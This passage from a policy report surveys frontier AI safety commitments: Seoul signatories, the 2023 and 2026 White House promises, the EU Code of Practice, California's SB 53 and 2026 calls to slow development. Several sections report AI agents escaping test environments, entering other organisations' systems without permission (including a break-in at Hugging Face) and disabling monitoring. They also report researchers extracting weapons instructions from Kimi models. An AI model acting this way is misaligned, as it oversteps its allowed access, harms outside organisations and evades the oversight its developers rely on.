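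The binding rules also apply mainly to services in China, so they give little protection against someone abroad who downloads an open-weight Chinese model and removes its safeguards. Mint reports that Moonshot, which has not signed the Seoul commitments, began a review in 2026 after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

### Why a foreign pledge may seem unnecessary

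A Chinese developer has far more reason to satisfy the regulator that can block its product than to honor the Seoul commitments, which foreign officials can't enforce. China's government also prefers agreements between states. A company that publishes strict thresholds takes on a burden that its domestic rivals don't have, in a market where the government wants rapid adoption.

Singer adds that Chinese policymakers consider an idea more legitimate when they can trace it to Chinese origins. In 2023, China launched its own global AI governance plan two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration. On this view, the domestic commitments may be a step towards international ones. There has been little evidence of this since 2024, as only two more Chinese companies have joined the Seoul commitments, both in February 2025.

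Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were more critical of this reliance on the state, writing that leaving the matter entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI. This criticism is more convincing for severe risks, which the binding rules barely cover, than for ordinary harms, where a company that complies with a detailed mandatory standard may do more than one that writes its own.

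Zhipu and MiniMax may have signed because a foreign pledge could help them attract customers abroad, though neither would gain much from a promise it visibly failed to keep. Zhipu has gone nearly two years past the February 2025 deadline without any penalty.

### Zhipu on the US Entity List

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed at Seoul, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send companies on this list any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department said Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu denies having military ties.

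Zhipu remained a signatory of the Seoul commitments after the listing, and the British government still named it as one in June 2026. US export law does not prevent a Chinese company from writing a safety framework and publishing it online. Each signatory carries out the commitments on its own, so they do not require an American company to send Zhipu anything.

A more demanding agreement would quickly run into export restrictions. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, six American companies, have agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and new capabilities that could cause widespread harm. If Zhipu asked to join, the others would probably have to check whether each unpublished warning contained technology they needed a licence to share. Joint testing of unreleased models would raise the same problem. Export rules generally exempt published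 information, so the companies could still exchange thresholds, test methods and results by publishing them, though Zhipu has so far not done so.

The listing may also have given other Chinese companies less reason to sign. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to join a safety agreement with its American rivals, and within a year it faced tighter US restrictions than MiniMax or 01.AI, which had not yet signed. The US government restricted Zhipu over alleged military links, not its safety record, but the listing showed that signing would not protect a company from US restrictions.

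## Two sets of promises to the White House, 2023 and 2026

Frontier developers have also made safety promises to the United States government. In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a shorter document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump.

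Ten of the sixteen companies in the 2023 group and all six in the 2026 group have also signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI have signed all three documents.

### The eight promises of 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions about compliance and answered each for all sixteen companies.

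| Promise | What the companies undertook | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
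| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

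In July 2023 the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so they did not apply to a company's next model if it fell slightly short of GPT-4. When the September group joined, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. The promises then covered every signatory's next flagship, even if the company was far behind the leaders. Eight months later, the Seoul text went back to comparing models with those of the whole industry.

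The companies said they intended to follow the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, so that condition had not been met at the federal level. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

### How the researchers scored them

Each of the 30 questions quotes a phrase from the White House text. A company earned one point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues accepted blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents available by 31 December 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

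Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed the disagreements largely to ambiguous promises and the companies' uneven documentation of their work. "Protecting children", for example, could mean blocking the generation of abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

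Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how the method worked. This promise has three questions:

1. Does the company have security practices for its weights? Yes. Anthropic had described several, including two-party control, under which no employee can act alone.
2. Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? Yes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy referred to one.
3. Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? No. The policy discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights.

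Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. A more lenient scorer might have given it the third point, since two-party control limits access. With so few questions per promise, one such judgement moves a company's score by 33 percentage points.

### What the scores show

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date for evidence.

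Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interest. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only two to attack their own models across the full range of dangers the White House had listed, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. The researchers judged that none of the sixteen had a programme that helped citizens understand AI.

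The 53 per cent average somewhat overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them do not make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave these companies full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the average would be about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues also credited a company for a helpful step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point on protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

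Companies scored lowest on model weight security, and eleven of them, including Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or monitoring, so a security failure can undo most of the other safeguards.

The study gives two averages for the promise on weight security, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. The text lists it among the eleven companies with zero, while the detailed table gives it all three points. The lower figure is probably intended, because according to the text no company received full marks. Weight security ranks last either way, and the discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.

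The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September 2023 group 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the researchers suggest that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the promises better. That may be right, but signing early is by itself a poor guide to a company's score. Six of the first seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and they averaged 74 per cent. Inflection AI, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 per cent, no better than the weakest of the September group. Membership also helped companies earn up to two points for information sharing, and the members are mostly large companies with plenty of staff to write and publish documents.

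### What an outside scorer cannot see

Only the promise on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A zero on any other promise can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but didn't disclose it. Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, since details of how they guard their weights would help a thief, and they may not be free to disclose what they have told a government. But at least one company answered each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably have safely disclosed as much.

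Scorers can also give too much credit. They award a point when a company describes an insider-threat programme, but they cannot check whether the programme has any staff. They also cannot tell whether a promise changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI would surely have red-teamed its own models before release even if the White House had not asked.

The companies' own claims do not fill these gaps. Meta said it had met the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws but did not specify that it covered AI systems. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they had done about each part and which of those actions they would not have taken without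 the promise. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, though the page does not prove that those actions were sufficient.

### What changed after the study

Some of the scores are out of date. Meta and NVIDIA, for example, published safety frameworks in early 2025 that cover the security of model weights, according to METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks. Under the same evidence rules, both would probably score above zero today.

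Government policy has changed more. Biden's order placed mandatory requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026, 17 months after revoking it, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the new order. A company risks little by supporting such a review, since it can decline to take part.

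AI models then broke out of their test environments in a series of incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies had promised in 2023 to study what their models could do with tools, and three years later the tests themselves were causing harm.

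### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The White House accord is one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for NVIDIA, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, its president, for OpenAI. Trump signed too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

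1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
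4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

If a model under test finds a way onto the open internet, the first layer should detect this and cut the connection. If the alarm fails, the internal team should find out why and get it fixed. The external auditor should notice if the team never tests the alarm, and the directors should hear about it from someone other than the managers responsible.

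The accord addresses a weakness that SaferAI's researchers had found in the companies' safety frameworks, most of which did not provide for internal audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its model broke into Hugging Face. An internal team reporting directly to the board might have been harder to ignore, if the directors were willing to slow a launch.

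The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that governments might eventually write the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

### What the accord leaves out

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can hire its own outside "auditor or evaluator" and can choose either kind. An evaluator typically tests how a model behaves, whereas an auditor checks whether a company's procedures exist and work.

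The auditor reports to the board committee, and press summaries of the accord also mention no duty to publish the findings or even the auditor's name. The accord's stated aim, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI, but without published findings, customers and the public will have to rely on the companies' own statements.

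The accord has no legal force and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act if someone misused the models, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies that mislead consumers. A company could still be held liable for the kind of failure the accord is meant to prevent. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, but the claim relies on computer-access law, not the accord.

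All six signatories of the 2026 accord are American, whereas the 2023 group included Cohere, a Canadian company. No foreign government is a party to the accord. It would not prevent the White House from repeating its reported September request to keep new models from British testers, and it gives the British no right to see an auditor's report.

Several important American companies are also missing, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023 and at Seoul. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which gives no reason.

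Press summaries of the accord mention neither thresholds nor a halt clause. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's controls had correctly identified a model as able to help terrorists make a biological weapon, the accord would leave the board to decide what to do next. All six signatories already accepted a halt clause at Seoul, but the reported text does not link the accord to that commitment.

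### The first deadlines

The accord set no deadlines. The Trump administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set some, with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

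Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls these the first official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding" accord. They give journalists a particular day on which to ask about a general promise. But the order is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An auditor hired in December may have to wait, or start by helping to decide what it will later check, which would compromise its independence.

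Progress by individual companies is harder to establish. All six have agreed to the dates, but the White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not name any auditor the companies have hired or report on each company separately.

- OpenAI has described the most new machinery. The safety cases and reviews that it announced in November resemble the accord's first layer, although it presented them as part of its own risk management.
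- Anthropic's policy already provided for some outside review, which the accord would make a regular duty.
- Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI are credited in coverage of the December meeting with nothing beyond agreeing to the dates. xAI probably has the most to do, since its framework no longer firmly promises outside testing.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly present the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He justified leaving the work to them by saying that the models are very complex and that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. Complexity is a real obstacle for a new regulator, but also for the external auditors on whom the accord depends, and the usual remedy is to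 give outsiders more access and time.

Amodei, who had called earlier in September for the industry to slow down, was more reserved than the other executives. He said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still being discussed.

The most detailed criticism comes from the auditing business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, an evaluator agrees to examine only a few safeguards, finds them sound and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. The evaluator's objectivity would be even more doubtful if it had helped design those safeguards. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties and explain in their reports what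 they did not examine.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business. But her argument does not depend on this interest. Financial auditors work under standards for independence and competence because the company that pays for an audit benefits from a clean result, and an AI developer that hires its own evaluator has the same conflict of interest.

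Others think no version of the accord would be enough. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Federal legislation looks unlikely soon, because Trump opposes it and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

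### Which promises are easier to check

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies, not all American | Six American companies |
| Content | Eight promises, from watermarks to cancer research | Four layers of control over frontier models |
| Dates | Immediate start, no date for finishing | Two deadlines, added in December 2026 |
| Role of outsiders | Attacking models and reporting flaws | Assessing whether the company's controls work |
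| Publication | Models' abilities, limits and risks | No duty reported |
| Penalty | None | None |

The 2026 accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, since it is easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "advanced privacy". The accord also suits its signatories better. In 2023 the White House asked Salesforce and OpenAI for the same protection of model weights, although some signatories hardly develop models. Five of the accord's six signatories are leading developers of frontier models, and the sixth, NVIDIA, trains its own models and sells the chips that the others use.

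However, the 2023 promises make more information public. They commit companies to reporting on each major model, and without those reports Wang and colleagues would have had little to score. The most useful product of the 2026 accord, the auditor's findings, goes to a committee of directors.

If the accord were scored by the 2023 method in February 2027, each of the six companies would get full marks for announcing that it had a team, an auditor, internal standards and a board committee that had met. Two companies would score the same even if one's auditor spent a week on a single safeguard and the other's had months of access to everything. To tell these audits apart, an outsider would need to know at least who the auditors were, what they examined and what they found.

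## The EU Code of Practice and other laws that build on company promises

The White House accord has no legal force, but the European Union and California have turned some similar promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show they comply. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it.

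### A voluntary code under a binding law

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

Like the Seoul definition of a frontier model, the Act's test for these models covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that disagrees has to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, whereas a Seoul signatory can decide for itself that its model falls outside the commitments.

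Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code's safety and security chapter over nine months, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the full text. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The drafters of that chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

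The Code adds no legal obligations to those in the Act, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Companies that sign and follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

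### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The Commission listed 22 signatories in September 2026, including nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul signatories that signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
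| Other companies that signed all three chapters | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Seoul signatories not on the list | 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

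No Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed the Code. The Act still applies to the models they offer in Europe. Publishing a model's weights under a free licence exempts its developer from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Mistral's signature is the most surprising, because the company has not published the full framework it promised at Seoul. If any of its models carries systemic risk, the Code commits Mistral to writing a framework and giving it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Mistral might not have to publish it.

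### Where the Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Finish one at least two weeks before release and reassess it every year |
| Thresholds | Company sets them and gives its reasons | Company sets measurable tiers and adds a safety margin |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Proceed only after judging the risk acceptable |
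| External evaluators | Explain what part they play, "if at all" | Must test the model, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| Public reporting | Report on implementation, except for sensitive details | Publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk |

The EU Code of Practice requires a company to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. In the yearly assessment, the company must also list every instance in which it did not follow the framework and explain why. The Seoul commitments do not require such a list.

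The Code requires companies to define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a company's newest model reaches its top tier for cyberattacks, the company must define a higher one. Companies must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that tests underestimate a model or that attackers get around safeguards.

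**External evaluators** must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It can skip outside tests if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. None of the twelve published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised evaluators this freedom to publish.

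The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. An attack like OpenAI's on Hugging Face would fall under the five-day limit.

The Code still lets each company set its own risk tiers and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is also weaker than the Seoul text on public reporting, because the public might see only a summary of a company's safety report, with commercially sensitive details removed. The AI Office should receive the full report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version. By comparison, Google published its detailed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 34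 days after release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million.

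Enforcement against models that were already on the market when the duties began will start only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but not these enforcement powers.

The Commission has begun by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. The first set asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading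 answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The AI Office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which the Seoul commitments lack.

The Commission then turned to the incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case even an honest company could miss a five-day deadline.

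On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers a company's internal tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during that research. The Code helps the Commission only partly, because although its signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout development, the Code cannot extend the Act. If the Act does not cover internal tests, that part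 of the Code is a company commitment with no legal force.

The Commission also has to verify what companies report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. In 2025, the Code's drafters had similarly called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

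### California's SB 53 and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

The law, as quoted by METR, requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, according to the California Legislature's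 *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by violating its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having outside experts test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then releases a model they have not tested. A Seoul signatory that did this would face criticism, but under SB 53 the attorney general could sue the company. Releasing the untested model would not violate the framework if it stated only that experts "may" test models.

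A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. The law made the change more visible but did not prevent it. SB 53 also does not require an independent audit. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risk, but the company decides how much of that work they do.

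Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York was already considering its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

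### The first cases and allegations

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation. As of early December, California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

The state did sue OpenAI on other grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta blamed a culture that put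 growth ahead of safety and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

He may have preferred these laws because they offer stronger remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB 53, he could seek at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

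Bonta also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. If the court agrees, a company's public statements about safety could have legal consequences in California even without an AI law. That would encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky, although Bonta also criticised OpenAI for its lack of transparency.

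OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It said it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

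### Did the promises prepare the ground for law or delay it?

The main evidence that company promises made these laws easier to pass is that the two overlap in content. Leading companies had already published safety frameworks when the Code and SB 53 made such frameworks part of regulation in 2025. METR prints passages from the companies' frameworks beside matching passages of the Code and SB 53. For example, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which the Code and SB 53 also call for. Legislators could therefore require something that leading companies were already doing, which made it harder for those companies to call the rules unworkable.

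The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the first White House commitments, so the companies' promises cannot explain why the EU legislated. They better explain the form of the Act's rules on the most advanced models.

The strongest evidence that promises delayed law comes from Britain and Washington. Britain has relied on voluntary access to models since 2023 and still has no frontier AI law. In the same period, the White House has obtained two sets of voluntary promises, while Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In both places, the promises let governments announce something without passing a law. But fear of losing investment and, in Washington, open opposition to regulation might have prevented legislation anyway.

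In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it four months after the Seoul summit. The timing does not show that the companies' promises influenced him. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying also weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. Lobbying explains the loss of those provisions more directly than the promises do.

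On this evidence, company promises influenced what the laws require more than whether governments passed them. One drawback is that SB 53 enforces standards each company writes for itself, so a company that expects the attorney general to hold it to its framework has a reason to promise less. The EU's Act reduces this problem by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever they promise in their frameworks. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has that duty, and it must now convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

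## The 2026 pledges by rival labs to slow down

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 limits how quickly companies may build more capable models. From June 2026, the leading American developers argued for such a limit. Their staff asked the US government for help, their chief executives published essays, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. But by early December no two companies appear to have agreed to slow down together, and each had promised to do less itself than it urged the industry to do.

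### From the staff letter to the chief executives

In June Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build more capable successors. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Anthropic attached this condition because a company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

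Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but a company that slows alone loses customers to its rival. Each therefore races unless it can be sure of what the other is doing.

The problem became more urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

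The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their statement did not bind their employers. OpenAI also endorsed the idea only as a future possibility. Its reply, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dropped the "if" on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. And he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars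 in damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of external evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

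Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks. No such models existed when people first called for a pause.

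Altman agreed, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a third supporter but does not list Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

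President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House accord, which he signed with six companies at the end of that month, does not limit the pace of development.

### What each company promised and what it urged

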